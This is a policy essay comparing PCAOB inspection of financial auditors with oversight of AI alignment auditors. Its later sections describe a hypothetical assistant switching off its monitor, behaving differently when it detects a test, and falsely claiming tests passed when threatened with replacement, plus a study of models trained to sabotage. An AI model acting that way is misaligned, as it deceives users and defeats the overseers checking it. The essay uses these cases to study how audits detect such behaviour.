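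Psychologists have found some support for emphasizing process. People who expect to explain how they decided tend to weigh the evidence more evenly than people who answer only for results, who are more likely to keep defending an earlier choice. For an auditor, that choice might be accepting the client's reserve last year.

PCAOB inspections already judge process, at least formally, because a finding concerns the evidence the auditor had when signing. Rewarding good work would be a bigger change, because inspection reports don't mention it. PCAOB staff listed that omission as a topic for discussion in 2026, so this could change.

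Publishing praise would take little effort, and other firms could learn from it. Bonuses are riskier, since auditors in the experiments on rewards for scepticism sometimes became less sceptical afterwards. Inspectors would also have to choose which files to consider for praise. If firms could nominate their own files, they would put extra work into a few audits and learn little about the rest.

### The judgment framework of 2008

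Even without offering rewards, a regulator could promise not to punish a reasonable judgment. In 2007 the SEC appointed an advisory committee on financial reporting, chaired by Robert Pozen, an investment executive. Companies and auditors complained that regulators' second-guessing encouraged them to seek detailed rules instead of using judgment.

The committee's final report, in August 2008, recommended that the SEC publish a policy on how it evaluates accounting judgments and that the PCAOB do the same for auditing judgments. Regulators would consider the facts reasonably available at the time, the alternatives the person examined, the reasons for the choice, and the documentation. They would respect a reasonable decision that the record supported, even if they would have decided differently.

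If the retailer's auditors had checked January's returns, explained their range and signed before a manufacturing defect came to light in March and doubled the number of returns, they could benefit from such a policy. They shouldn't benefit if their memo left out January, however polished it was. But the reviewer would have to notice the omission, and a well-organised memo can make that harder.

Early discussions had included a safe harbour, a legal protection for anyone who followed a set process. Investor advocates feared that firms would learn to produce the required paperwork for weak judgments and then use it to defend them. The committee settled for a policy statement, which would not have bound a court, but the SEC never issued one. The financial crisis reached its worst point the month after the report, which probably made it harder to win support for giving accountants more benefit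 of the doubt.

Britain has adopted the method without promising to protect auditors who use it. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) published its *Professional Judgement Guidance* in June 2022. It encourages auditors to recognise when a matter needs judgment, approach it with the right mindset, work through the evidence and alternatives, and consult others. It also covers conditions that distort judgment, such as time pressure. The guidance isn't binding, and the FRC can still criticise the result when an auditor has followed it. This largely addresses the concern that auditors would use such guidance to shield themselves from criticism, but it does little to reassure auditors who worry about being judged in hindsight.

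### What QC 1000 requires of firms

Both ideas centre the review on the individual judgment, whereas the PCAOB's new standard, QC 1000, covers the firm's system for controlling quality. It replaces standards that the accounting profession wrote before the PCAOB existed. Firms must identify the specific risks to the quality of their audits and design a system to deal with them, according to Accounting Today's *SEC approves PCAOB quality control standard*. They must evaluate the system every year and report to the PCAOB on its *Form QC*, which includes a certification by the people responsible for the system.

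For example, a firm whose teams often accept management's assumptions might respond by having a valuation specialist review every large estimate. The firm would then have to check whether the specialists did those reviews and whether they caught anything.

The SEC approved the standard in September 2024 by three votes to two. Global Relay's *SEC approves new PCAOB Quality Control Standard QC 1000* reports that the Republican commissioners objected to hasty drafting and to the burden on smaller firms. The standard was due to take effect on 15 December 2025, but the PCAOB postponed it by a year. Ho's *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism* reports that the new board voted unanimously on 9 September 2026 to amend it.

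The PCAOB (2026) said that the amendments would cut compliance costs without compromising investor protection. The main changes are:

- Firms with no audits or other engagements covered by the rules no longer have to design a system for work they don't do.
- The largest firms no longer need an external quality control function, meaning at least one person able to exercise independent judgment about the system.
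- A firm can choose the date of its annual evaluation, which had been 30 September for everyone.
- When deciding whether its system has a deficiency, a firm can take into account other measures that address the same risk.
- A firm that finds a fault in one audit has to check for similar faults elsewhere only if the fault did or could leave an opinion without enough evidence, or make the overall conclusion inappropriate.
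- Firms must keep the records of their system for five years instead of seven.

The change to the search for similar faults could matter more than it seems. If a reviewer finds that one team used a sample that was slightly too small but had plenty of other evidence, the firm may look no further, even though other teams might have made the same mistake without such evidence. A firm's system exists partly to catch such patterns, and the amendment gives firms less reason to look for them.

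The SEC approved the amendments on 2 November 2026, according to Vien, so QC 1000 takes effect in its amended form on 15 December.

### The staff's model for inspections

The PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants to build inspections on QC 1000. In *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Plans Overhaul of Audit Inspections to Protect Investors*, Ho (2026) reports that Logothetis compared this to aviation, where he said the Federal Aviation Administration checks an airline's maintenance records and internal processes rather than picking 30 or 55 aircraft from its fleet and certifying each one at the door. Logothetis also recalled from his years at Ernst & Young that firms identify the clients most likely to face inspection and "send an army of people" to review those files.

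The aviation analogy is weaker than it sounds because a bad audit, unlike an aircraft crash, can go unnoticed for years. An audit regulator therefore gets much less warning that a firm's processes have failed.

In May 2026 the PCAOB set up an outside panel, the Inspections Modernization Council, to advise on the change. On 24 August it posted slides from the council's summer meetings (PCAOB, 2026). The slides are a staff draft, and the board had authorised their release but had not approved the ideas in them.

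Under the staff's model, inspectors would start by rating the firm's risk. The slides by PCAOB staff group the factors under four headings:

- Clients and audits, including the size and complexity of the clients, their restatements and whether audit fees are sufficient.
- People and culture, including pay, staff turnover, experience and private equity ownership.
- The quality control system, including the firm's annual evaluation, its internal inspections and its use of AI.
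- Outside evidence, such as past PCAOB findings, lawsuits, SEC comment letters and short sellers' reports.

The staff give no formula for combining these factors and say the weights may differ between firms. The rating would determine how much inspectors test, as the table shows.

| | Lower-risk firm | Higher-risk firm |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional reviews, firms inspected every year | 10 to 25 | 25 to 60 |
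| Traditional reviews, firms inspected every three years | 1 to 5 | 1 to 10 |
| Targeted reviews of risky audits | Additional, no number given | Additional, no number given |
| Tests of the firm's key controls | Smaller sample, with some reliance on the firm's own tests | Larger sample, with no reliance on the firm's own tests |

The slides describe the traditional reviews as random. Inspectors now randomly choose only about 12 of the 64 audits they review at each Big Four firm, so a random sample of 25 to 60 would give a much better picture of ordinary audits, though a sample of ten would not. If 10 per cent of a firm's audits are deficient, ten random reviews have a 35 per cent chance of finding none of them. The chance falls to 7 per cent with 25 reviews and to about 0.2 per cent with 60.

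Logothetis told investors in April that he did not want to reduce the number of audits the PCAOB looks at. Under the staff's model, inspectors could still avoid a reduction by adding enough targeted reviews. The staff were undecided and asked the council whether selections should be mainly random, mainly risk-based or a mixture.

To judge the firm's system, inspectors would rate a fault's impact and the likelihood that it could affect other audits or parts of the system. A high-impact fault would count as a deficiency even if that likelihood was low. A moderate-impact fault would count only if the likelihood was at least moderate, and a low-impact fault only if the likelihood was high. Inspectors would then look for root causes and decide whether the fault was isolated or systemic.

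The staff also propose that the PCAOB decide sooner whether a firm has fixed its quality control system. The PCAOB has historically taken between four months and three years to decide after the firm's 12-month repair period ends. The proposed goal is four to nine months.

### A new scale for findings

The draft would replace Parts I.A, I.B and I.C of the inspection report with a public section that grades each audit:

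- "Audit Failure / Not Independent" means that the firm lacked sufficient appropriate evidence for an opinion and should do more work to support it, or that it may not have been independent of its client.
- "Improvement Required" means that the firm broke a standard in a significant way, but that its other evidence or procedures reduced the severity. A material misstatement is unlikely, and the opinion needs no more work.
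- "No / Limited Improvement Required" means that inspectors found nothing significant and the file supports the opinion.

In its audit of Issuer D, a financial company, KPMG did not evaluate the company's valuation assumptions. On the published facts, this Part I.A finding would probably become an "Audit Failure", because KPMG would still need to test those assumptions.

KPMG could get the lower grade by pointing to other evidence in the file, such as a sale of similar assets near the recorded value. The grade would also depend on the possible size of the error, so the same weak procedure could receive different grades at different companies. The $12 million gap in the earlier hypothetical valuation would be very serious for a company with $50 million of profit but perhaps tolerable for one with $1 billion.

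This addresses the fair complaint that a Part I.A finding currently gives readers little idea of how bad the fault was. Firms want inspectors to separate serious problems from lesser ones. The Center for Audit Quality's *Comment Letter on PCAOB Strategic Priorities* (2026) asked for reports focused on "material matters". The Texas accountants' society TXCPA's *PSC Supports PCAOB Draft Strategic Plan Goals and Objectives* (2026) recommended a clearer framework for distinguishing severe deficiencies from less serious ones.

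But the staff would also let inspectors consider the results of repair work when grading. If KPMG went back and found that the assumptions were sound, the finding might drop to "Improvement Required", even though the later work couldn't change what the auditors knew when they signed. The outcome would then affect a grade that is supposed to reflect only the original work. Inspectors could avoid this by recording the grade before they see the repair results and reporting those results separately.

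The scale would also make it hard to compare new results with old ones. Some of today's Part I.A findings would become "Improvement Required", so the headline number could fall even if audits stayed the same. Other findings would become public for the first time, including some significant problems with evidence. Less significant breaches from Part I.B would disappear, and apparently so would independence breaches that the firm found itself. To separate a change in labels from a change in audits, the PCAOB would need to publish results under both systems for at least a year.

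### What the board adopted

The PCAOB's *Draft 2026-2030 Strategic Plan Goals and Objectives* (2026), published in July, proposed that inspections focus on whether firms' systems identify risks, correct faults promptly and stop them from recurring. Reviews of individual audits would "supplement and reinforce" this work. The PCAOB also promised clearer and faster reports, but the draft did not specify a number of reviews or a grading scale.

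The board approved the final plan in November. According to Umesh, the PCAOB will overhaul its inspection and registration systems to spot problems faster, and will make its findings more transparent. He doesn't mention the staff's review numbers or their scale. The board has therefore committed to a change in emphasis, but there is no public sign that it has adopted the staff's model. It also can't abandon individual reviews altogether, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires them.

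### British and Canadian practice

Two other regulators already combine file reviews with checks on the firm's system. Britain's FRC gives each inspected audit one of four grades: good, limited improvements required, improvements required, or significant improvements required. It sends its report to the audit firm and the chair of the company's audit committee. Its public reports on the largest firms include examples of good practice. In July 2023 the FRC put 77 per cent of the audits it had inspected at those firms in the top two grades.

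Canada's regulator, CPAB, uses a definition closer to the American staff's "Audit Failure". It reports a significant finding when the firm breached auditing standards in a material area and must do more work to support its opinion or make major changes to its approach. Its 2025 rate of significant findings was 23 per cent, against 8 per cent for Part I.A findings at the Big Four in the United States. CPAB covers more firms and chooses different audits, so the gap doesn't show that Canadian auditors are worse, but it does suggest that a demanding definition can still produce a high rate.

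Both countries can also provide evidence that the United States doesn't yet have. Audit firms in both countries have worked since December 2022 under versions of ISQM 1, the international standard on quality management, which also requires an annual evaluation. Their regulators could check whether firms that rated their own systems highly went on to have fewer deficient audits.

### A good system above bad audits

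When the SEC approved QC 1000 in 2024, Erica Williams, then the PCAOB chair, said that "when a firm's QC system operates effectively, quality audits follow", according to CPA Practice Advisor's *SEC Green-Lights New PCAOB Quality Control Standard*. That is nearly true by definition if "effectively" means that the system produces good audits. It is hard to recognise an effective system without already knowing how good the audits are.

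Peer review is a discouraging precedent, since it also examined firms' systems and still gave Arthur Andersen a clean report. Logothetis draws the opposite lesson from Andersen. In his account, the firm's technical experts told the Enron partner what the accounting should be, and the system failed because it let him ignore them. A reviewer would have missed this problem by only confirming that the firm had experts to consult, but could have found it by listing every case in which a partner overruled them.

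System faults can cause bad audits. CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections* reports that Logothetis cited the 2023 case against Marcum, an audit firm that had grown faster than it could handle. Regulators alleged firm-wide quality control faults that showed up in individual audits as poor supervision, documentation and risk assessment. The connection is easy to see in hindsight, but inspectors would need to spot such a firm before its audits failed.

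A regulator that relies on files alone runs the opposite risk. The Dutch court that annulled two firms' fines in 2017 wouldn't infer from a few bad audits that a firm had breached its own duty. Evidence about the firm's system might supply the missing proof, because it could show that the same missing check caused several failures.

To find out how much inspectors can learn from a firm's system, the PCAOB could grade each firm's system first and then have a separate team, unaware of the grade, review a random sample of the firm's audits. If the grades predict audit quality, firms with better grades should have fewer deficient audits and, over several years, fewer restatements. But there are too few large firms for this test to be conclusive. With the 14 firms that the PCAOB inspected annually in 2024, the correlation between grades and either outcome would have to be stronger than about 0.53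 for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

Tests inside firms would give stronger evidence. A firm that planned to introduce specialist reviews of large estimates could start with half of its offices, chosen at random. Inspectors who didn't know which offices had started could then compare audits from both groups. If the reviews cut the share of deficient audits from 10 to 5 per cent, the test would need about 430 audits in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that drop. The PCAOB reviews roughly that many audits in total each year, so the test would have to include several firms or run for several years.

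The staff's model could make the question harder to answer. A firm rated lower-risk might get only ten random reviews, and fewer reviews find fewer bad audits, so a mistaken rating would tend to look correct. Until the PCAOB knows how well its ratings predict audit quality, it would learn more by randomly reviewing the same number of audits at lower-risk and higher-risk firms and using the targeted reviews to focus on risk.

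## Who answers today for the judgment in an AI alignment audit

The law lets the PCAOB examine files, outcomes and firms, so it can debate which of them to judge. No regulator has comparable power over alignment auditors, who examine AI systems for harmful or hidden aims that the developer did not intend. A few developers already let outsiders attempt such audits before they release a model. In 2026 Illinois and California passed laws on AI auditing, and six technology companies promised the White House to use outside auditors. None of these measures provides for routine re-examination of finished audits.

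### What an alignment auditor looks at

Alignment auditors work with four main kinds of evidence:

- Behavioural tests. The auditor puts the model in an invented situation where it could misbehave, and counts how often it does.
- Transcripts. These record what the model wrote and did, in tests or in real use. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which can help explain an action, but the written reasoning may not match the process that produced it.
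- The model's internal workings. Researchers look for patterns of activity inside the model that go with deception, for example, and alter them to see whether its behaviour changes. Nobody can yet read a model's aims directly from its insides.
- The developer's records. These cover how the developer trained the model, what its own staff found and what went wrong after release.

An outsider with an ordinary customer account can run behavioural tests, but needs the developer's help to see most of the other evidence.

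Suppose an auditor gives a coding assistant 2,000 simulated office tasks. In each one, the assistant could finish faster by switching off a program that monitors it. It switches the program off three times.

The auditor first has to decide whether these tests are enough. They cover one kind of misbehaviour, and an assistant that leaves the monitor alone might still lie about whether its code works. The clothing retailer's auditor faced a similar question about January's returns but could work from the list of figures in the accounts, whereas nobody has a complete list of the ways a model can be misaligned.

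The auditor must then decide whether three bad results matter. Three in 2,000 is 0.15 per cent, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.44 per cent. If customers ran a million such tasks a day and the assistant behaved as it did in the test, it would switch off its monitor between about 300 and 4,400 times a day. One auditor might accept that because a second safeguard would catch most cases, while another might see a tendency that could get worse in the next version. Alignment auditors have no rule of thumb for what is material, unlike financial auditors. Even a perfect score wouldn't rule out the problem, since a model that misbehaves in 0.15 per cent of tasks has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through all 2,000 without a failure.

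The assistant may also have behaved differently because it detected a test. Suppose it wrote in 800 of the 2,000 transcripts that the situation looked artificial, and all three failures came from the other 1,200. The auditor could discard the 800 and report a rate of 0.25 per cent. But even if the suspicion made no difference, all three failures would fall among the 1,200 by chance about 22 per cent of the time. The assistant might also have recognised some tests without saying so. The auditor could build more realistic tests, or rerun the tasks while trying to suppress the internal patterns that go with recognising a test. Both take time, and the auditor has to decide when to stop.

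### Two outside reviews

METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do on their own, published a review of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI gave METR access to the model before its release, let it read the model's written reasoning and answered a list of questions about the model's development. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research, by copying itself and surviving outside human control, or by sabotaging its developer's work. The review didn't cover other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

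METR says it doesn't accept payment from developers for its evaluations, although it accepts free use of their models. But it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it. METR disclosed this, so readers can take it into account, but they can't tell what OpenAI would have refused to approve. A company can argue with its financial auditor about a draft opinion but has no right to approve the final one.

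METR's conclusion also depended partly on OpenAI's answers. PCAOB inspectors faulted Ernst & Young for relying on management's word about foreign earnings, and an inspector might raise a similar objection here. METR, however, had no legal right to the records behind OpenAI's answers.

In early 2026, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had given Apollo early versions of the model in late January, less than two weeks before releasing it on 5 February. According to Anthropic's system card, the technical report that accompanied the release, Apollo saw no egregious misalignment in its preliminary tests, but the model often wrote that it might be in a test. Apollo decided that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken too long.

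PCAOB standards require the same restraint from a financial auditor who has too little evidence. A listed company normally can't meet its legal duties if its auditor declines to give an opinion on its accounts, whereas Anthropic carried out its own alignment assessment and released the model.

Reviewers who decline to conclude anything may also lose future work to less careful ones. METR and Apollo have reputations to protect, which gives them a reason to be careful, but no regulator is responsible for checking their files to see whether they were.

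### Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (originally SB 315) was the only American AI law that required third-party audits as of July 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). From 1 January 2028, it requires "large frontier developers" to hire an independent auditor every year. These are companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates.

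The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with section 10 of the Act, which isn't the same as checking whether its models are aligned. Section 10 requires the developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, how it uses outside assessors and how it handles the risk of a model getting around oversight inside the company. A model that escapes its developer's control can count as a catastrophic risk only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage.

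Suppose the coding assistant's developer has promised in its framework to run 2,000 monitoring tests and investigate any failure rate above 1 per cent. An auditor could confirm that the developer ran the tests, found a failure rate of 0.15 per cent and therefore kept its promise. For alignment, it matters more whether 1 per cent is a sensible limit. The auditor might raise that question, because the report must include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, but the Act doesn't clearly require an answer.

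**Who may audit.** The auditor must have demonstrated competence, which includes having employed or contracted with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do in financial auditing, but can't make the fee depend on the audit's result.

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial auditing, "generally accepted auditing standards" is the name of an established body of rules. Those rules can help an alignment auditor plan the work and stay independent, but they don't specify how many behavioural tests are enough.

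**Records.** The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. The report has to describe the auditor's methods and the nature of the information the auditor reviewed, name the people involved and carry the lead auditor's signature. But section 10 doesn't require the auditor to keep working papers, and the developer may restrict note-taking and copying or let the auditor read material only on its premises. These limits protect trade secrets and security, but an auditor who can't take notes off the premises can't build the kind of file AS 1215 requires. A later reviewer would learn what the auditor looked at, but not why the auditor considered it enough.

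Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The Act exempts any auditors' working papers that the state obtains from public records requests. The legislature evidently expected that the state might obtain some, but it didn't set up a programme for inspecting them.

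The penalties are also aimed at developers. The engrossed bill, an earlier version of the text from the Illinois General Assembly, allowed civil penalties against a developer for failing to get an audit, making false statements about risk or breaking its own framework. It set no penalty for an auditor who did poor work. The bill capped penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the Attorney General could seek them.

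### California: a register and a state designation

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Neither requires developers to hire an auditor, but they regulate auditors more extensively than Illinois does.

The first law, AB 1405, creates a public register. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems that an AI model needs to comply with state law. That would probably include a check on whether a developer follows the safety framework state law already requires, but it might exclude a review like Apollo's, which tests a model's behaviour without assessing legal compliance.

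Registered auditors must use "independent, objective, and impartial professional judgment", and their teams must have the necessary expertise. They can't audit their own work, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a material role in the subject of the audit while employed by the developer. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job with the developer only while they are working on the audit, so they could join the developer soon after finishing. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit.

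The auditor must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". For alignment, that qualification could remove much of this requirement. The California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature and warned that a register without clear standards would lead to inconsistent audits, according to a hearing summary by Citizen Portal. A supporter at the hearing compared registered AI auditors to the auditors of financial statements. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, pointed out that AI auditing was still developing and that audits were expensive, according to a California State Assembly analysis of an early draft.

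The law addresses part of this concern by requiring disclosure. Auditors must describe their procedures to the state, including the standards they use and the basis for any claims that their methods are accurate. In each report, they must describe what they didn't assess and any material gaps in their access or evidence. If the coding assistant's auditor had been unable to see the model's written reasoning, the auditor would have to disclose that in the report. But the auditor owes the report only to the developer, and the law doesn't require either of them to publish it.

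Auditors must keep the report and the documentation showing the basis for its results for at least ten years, three years longer than the PCAOB requires. California's Government Operations Agency may investigate an auditor after a complaint and obtain the information it reasonably needs. A violation can lead to removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General, but the agency must first let the auditor correct the problem or contest the removal.

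The investigator could therefore have a file to read, which Illinois doesn't guarantee. But somebody has to complain first. Outsiders usually won't see the report, and a developer with a favourable report has little reason to question it. The most likely complainant may be an employee of the auditor, and the law protects employees who report misconduct.

Licensed accountants can satisfy most of the rules on independence and reporting by following their own professional standards. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has violated the law, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy. This partly restores the reliance on state boards that weakened discipline before 2002.

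The second law, SB 813, lets the state designate some auditors as "independent verification organisations". Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, which promoted the bill, calls the framework voluntary. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety.

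Applicants must show that they have the expertise to assess an AI model's risks and can manage conflicts of interest. They also propose their own benchmarks and methods. This work is closer to alignment auditing than the compliance check in Illinois is, and a nonprofit such as METR could apply. Because applicants propose their own methods, two designated organisations could examine the same assistant differently and reach different conclusions without either breaking a rule.

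SB 813 doesn't set a general retention period for audit files, but it does require the agency to consider poor documentation when it writes rules for suspending or ending a designation. Other grounds it must consider include misrepresentation, conflicts of interest and conduct that casts doubt on the auditor's competence. These grounds could allow the agency to act against bad judgment, though an organisation that loses its designation could presumably keep working without it. Designated organisations must report every year on their methods and funding, but not on how well individual audits turned out.

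A developer may still want such an audit for protection in court. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that follows a standard identified under SB 813 counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence. A court might then examine the auditor's reasoning in detail, but only after something has gone wrong.

### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord*.

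The companies agreed to four layers of checks:

1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the others.

The structure resembles a listed company's internal controls, internal auditors, external auditor and audit committee. The main thing missing is a regulator above the external auditor.

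Under the accord quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), external auditors assess whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". As in Illinois, an auditor could confirm that a control works as the developer intended without deciding whether what the developer intended was enough.

Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord doesn't name a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Each company can choose its own auditor, and the companies will meet to develop standards together. The quoted commitments include no rules on what records an auditor must keep, and no way to inspect or punish one. Even the accounting profession's peer reviews had an overseer, the Public Oversight Board. The accord does say that it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law.

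Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. An embedded evaluator could follow a model through training instead of receiving it shortly before release. That might have given Apollo time for the experiments it needed. The evaluator could also see how staff respond to a bad result.

But someone who works alongside a developer's staff every day can become reluctant to criticise them, a worry Congress had about auditors in 2002. The value of the pledges depends on who pays the evaluators, who can remove them and whether they can publish without the company's approval. The accord doesn't settle these terms, and its third layer doesn't require an embedded auditor.

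*Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), an opinion piece about a "giant loophole" in the accord, appeared under the question "Who audits the AI auditors?" Desai's company sells AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in how governments answer that question. Federal legislators have circulated a draft bill that would license AI auditors, but it isn't law, and the PCAOB's "Super Intelligence Unit" deals only with financial audits.

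### The two sets of checks

Most of the rules in the right-hand column have yet to take effect.

| | Auditors of US listed companies | Alignment auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to work | PCAOB registration | California registration from 2029, for audits tied to state law |
| Standards | Written by the PCAOB and approved by the SEC | No agreed standard for how much evidence is enough |
| Records | Auditor keeps the file for seven years | Ten years for covered audits in California; in Illinois the developer keeps the report and may restrict the auditor's notes |
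| Routine inspection | Every year or every three years | None |
| Investigation | PCAOB and SEC, with or without a complaint | California agency, after a complaint |
| Sanctions | Fines, bars and loss of registration | Removal from California's register, referral to its Attorney General, or loss of a state designation |
| Public information about the auditor's work | Inspection reports and final disciplinary orders | Redacted audit reports in Illinois; registration details in California |

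## What inspecting alignment auditors would require

Researchers have proposed bodies that could inspect alignment auditors, and two of the proposals take the PCAOB as a model. Both are clearer about who could punish an auditor than about how an inspector would recognise a bad judgment.

### Proposals for overseeing AI auditors

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) draws lessons for auditing algorithms from audits in fields such as organic food, nursing homes and company accounts. Its main concern is harm such as discrimination in hiring or advertising, not hidden aims. It concludes that the PCAOB's record supports an audit oversight board for AI, either inside a public agency or as a separate institution. The board would monitor auditors and set the scope and standards of their work. It could discipline auditors who broke the standards, require auditors to rotate between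 clients and forbid them to sell other services to the companies they audit.

Raji and colleagues also want a register of audit reports, but they don't describe inspections of the files behind those reports. They would rather have a regulator choose the auditor, or a central fund pay for the audit, than let the audited company do both. They cite a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when a common pool paid them.

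In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) go further and call for a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" whose standards would need final approval from government. This body would accredit auditors and check their work, and it could revoke accreditation, fine auditors or refer serious violations to other authorities. Its remit would include misuse, information security and social harms as well as misaligned behaviour. Brundage works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, and his co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research.

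The paper leaves the method of inspection for later study but suggests re-performance, in which a second auditor with the same access repeats the audit. Re-performance is more practical here than in financial auditing because an AI auditor can automate many tests and rerun them with little effort, though somebody would still have to redo the interviews and reread the developer's records.

Brundage and colleagues expect the necessary laws to take time. Until then, they want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for independent studies of audit quality, including whether auditors who see the same evidence reach similar conclusions. The people running these studies could embarrass a poor auditor but would have no power to punish it.

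### An inspection of one alignment audit

Suppose the coding assistant's auditor also tests whether the assistant lies about its work. The auditor writes 100 scenarios in which the assistant's program fails its tests and a user asks how the tests went, then runs each scenario 50 times. In seven of the 5,000 runs, the assistant claims the program passed. The auditor decides the assistant misread some long test logs, calls the seven answers unimportant and signs a favourable report.

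Six months later, an inspector opens the file.

| What the file should hold | What the inspector could do with it |
|---|---|
| The exact model version, its standing instructions and its settings | Get the same saved model from the developer and check that it matches the released one |
| Every prompt, including those the auditor dropped | See whether the auditor removed scenarios that gave bad results |
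| All 5,000 runs, plus any trial runs | Recount the deceptive answers and see where they occurred |
| The rules for grading answers | Grade a sample again |
| The explanations the auditor considered and rejected | Test them on the saved model |
| The reasons for the conclusion, with dates | Check that they came before the signature |

Brundage and colleagues ask for much the same record, so that another auditor or an oversight body could reproduce the approach and verify the results. They also recommend pre-registration, writing down the questions, measures and criteria for success before running the tests. If this auditor had written beforehand that any scenario with a deception rate above 1 per cent needed more work, it would have been harder to call the results unimportant afterwards.

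The inspector starts by checking the count. If an automated grader read the 5,000 answers, it may have missed some deceptive ones. Even if the inspector rereads 500 of the 4,993 answers the grader passed and finds no mistakes, the grader could still have missed as many as 30 deceptive answers.

Next, the inspector sorts the seven answers by scenario. Six come from two scenarios in which the user says that the company will replace the assistant if the program fails. The deception rate is therefore 6 per cent in those two scenarios and about 0.02 per cent in the other 98, a difference that the auditor's overall rate of 0.14 per cent does not show. If the seven answers had fallen at random, the chance that some pair of scenarios would contain six of them would be about two in a million.

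Averages hid a similar signal in a real experiment. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, then had the company's automated auditing agent examine them. The agent produced about 2,100 transcripts per model, and some transcripts from each model showed clear sabotage. But the agent's summary reports and average scores exposed only one of the three models. A human auditor caught the other two by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

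The inspector can now test the auditor's explanation that the assistant was misreading the logs. The inspector runs each of the two scenarios 1,000 times with the threat of replacement and 1,000 times without it, keeping the test logs the same. If the explanation is right, the assistant should make about as many false claims either way. If it makes 118 with the threat and one without, the explanation is almost certainly wrong.

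### When a wrong judgment is also unreasonable

The auditor didn't have the new results, so they don't settle whether the auditor deserves a penalty. The file might show that the auditor noticed the cluster and read the assistant's written reasoning in all six runs, where the assistant cited the wrong line of the log each time. The auditor might also have tested a second safeguard, which reruns every program before release, and found that it caught all 300 failing programs in the test. If the report described the cluster and gave these reasons, the auditor was wrong about the cause but had a defensible basis for the conclusion.

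The judgment looks unreasonable if the auditor calculated only the overall rate and never sorted the answers, because the evidence was already in the file and sorting it would have taken minutes. Relying on the second safeguard only because the developer said it worked would be a similar failing.

In the worst version, the auditor saw the cluster, dropped the two scenarios as "unrealistic" and reported one deceptive answer in 4,900 runs. An auditor may have a good reason to exclude a scenario, but excluding it after seeing the results and not disclosing that is hard to defend. If legislators copied section 105 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the regulator could treat leaving the answers unsorted as negligence and hiding the exclusion as recklessness or worse.

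Many cases would fall between these. The inspector would have no accepted rule on how many scenarios to run or what rate matters, and might punish an auditor just for disagreeing. As a safeguard, the regulator could give the file, as it stood at signing, to five qualified auditors who work separately and don't know the later results. If none of them would have signed, the regulator has evidence that the judgment was unreasonable. If they split, it would do better to publish the case as guidance than to punish the auditor.

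Such splits may be common at first. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time about how to apply the health code. A randomised trial found that training and peer review made them more consistent.

### Where the comparison with accounting fails

The PCAOB was able to start with the accounting profession's own standards, but Brundage and colleagues say frontier AI auditing has no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed set of criteria. Even without such criteria, a new regulator could immediately require auditors to keep every run, disclose exclusions and test the developer's claims. But an auditor could meet all of these requirements and still run the wrong tests.

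There are also far fewer audits. An AI regulator might have only ten alignment audits to inspect. It could inspect them all without having to choose a sample, but it would learn little about an auditor's general standard from so few. If two of an auditor's ten audits were deficient, the auditor's underlying deficiency rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 56 per cent. With so few developers, it would also be almost impossible to publish a finding without revealing whose model it concerned.

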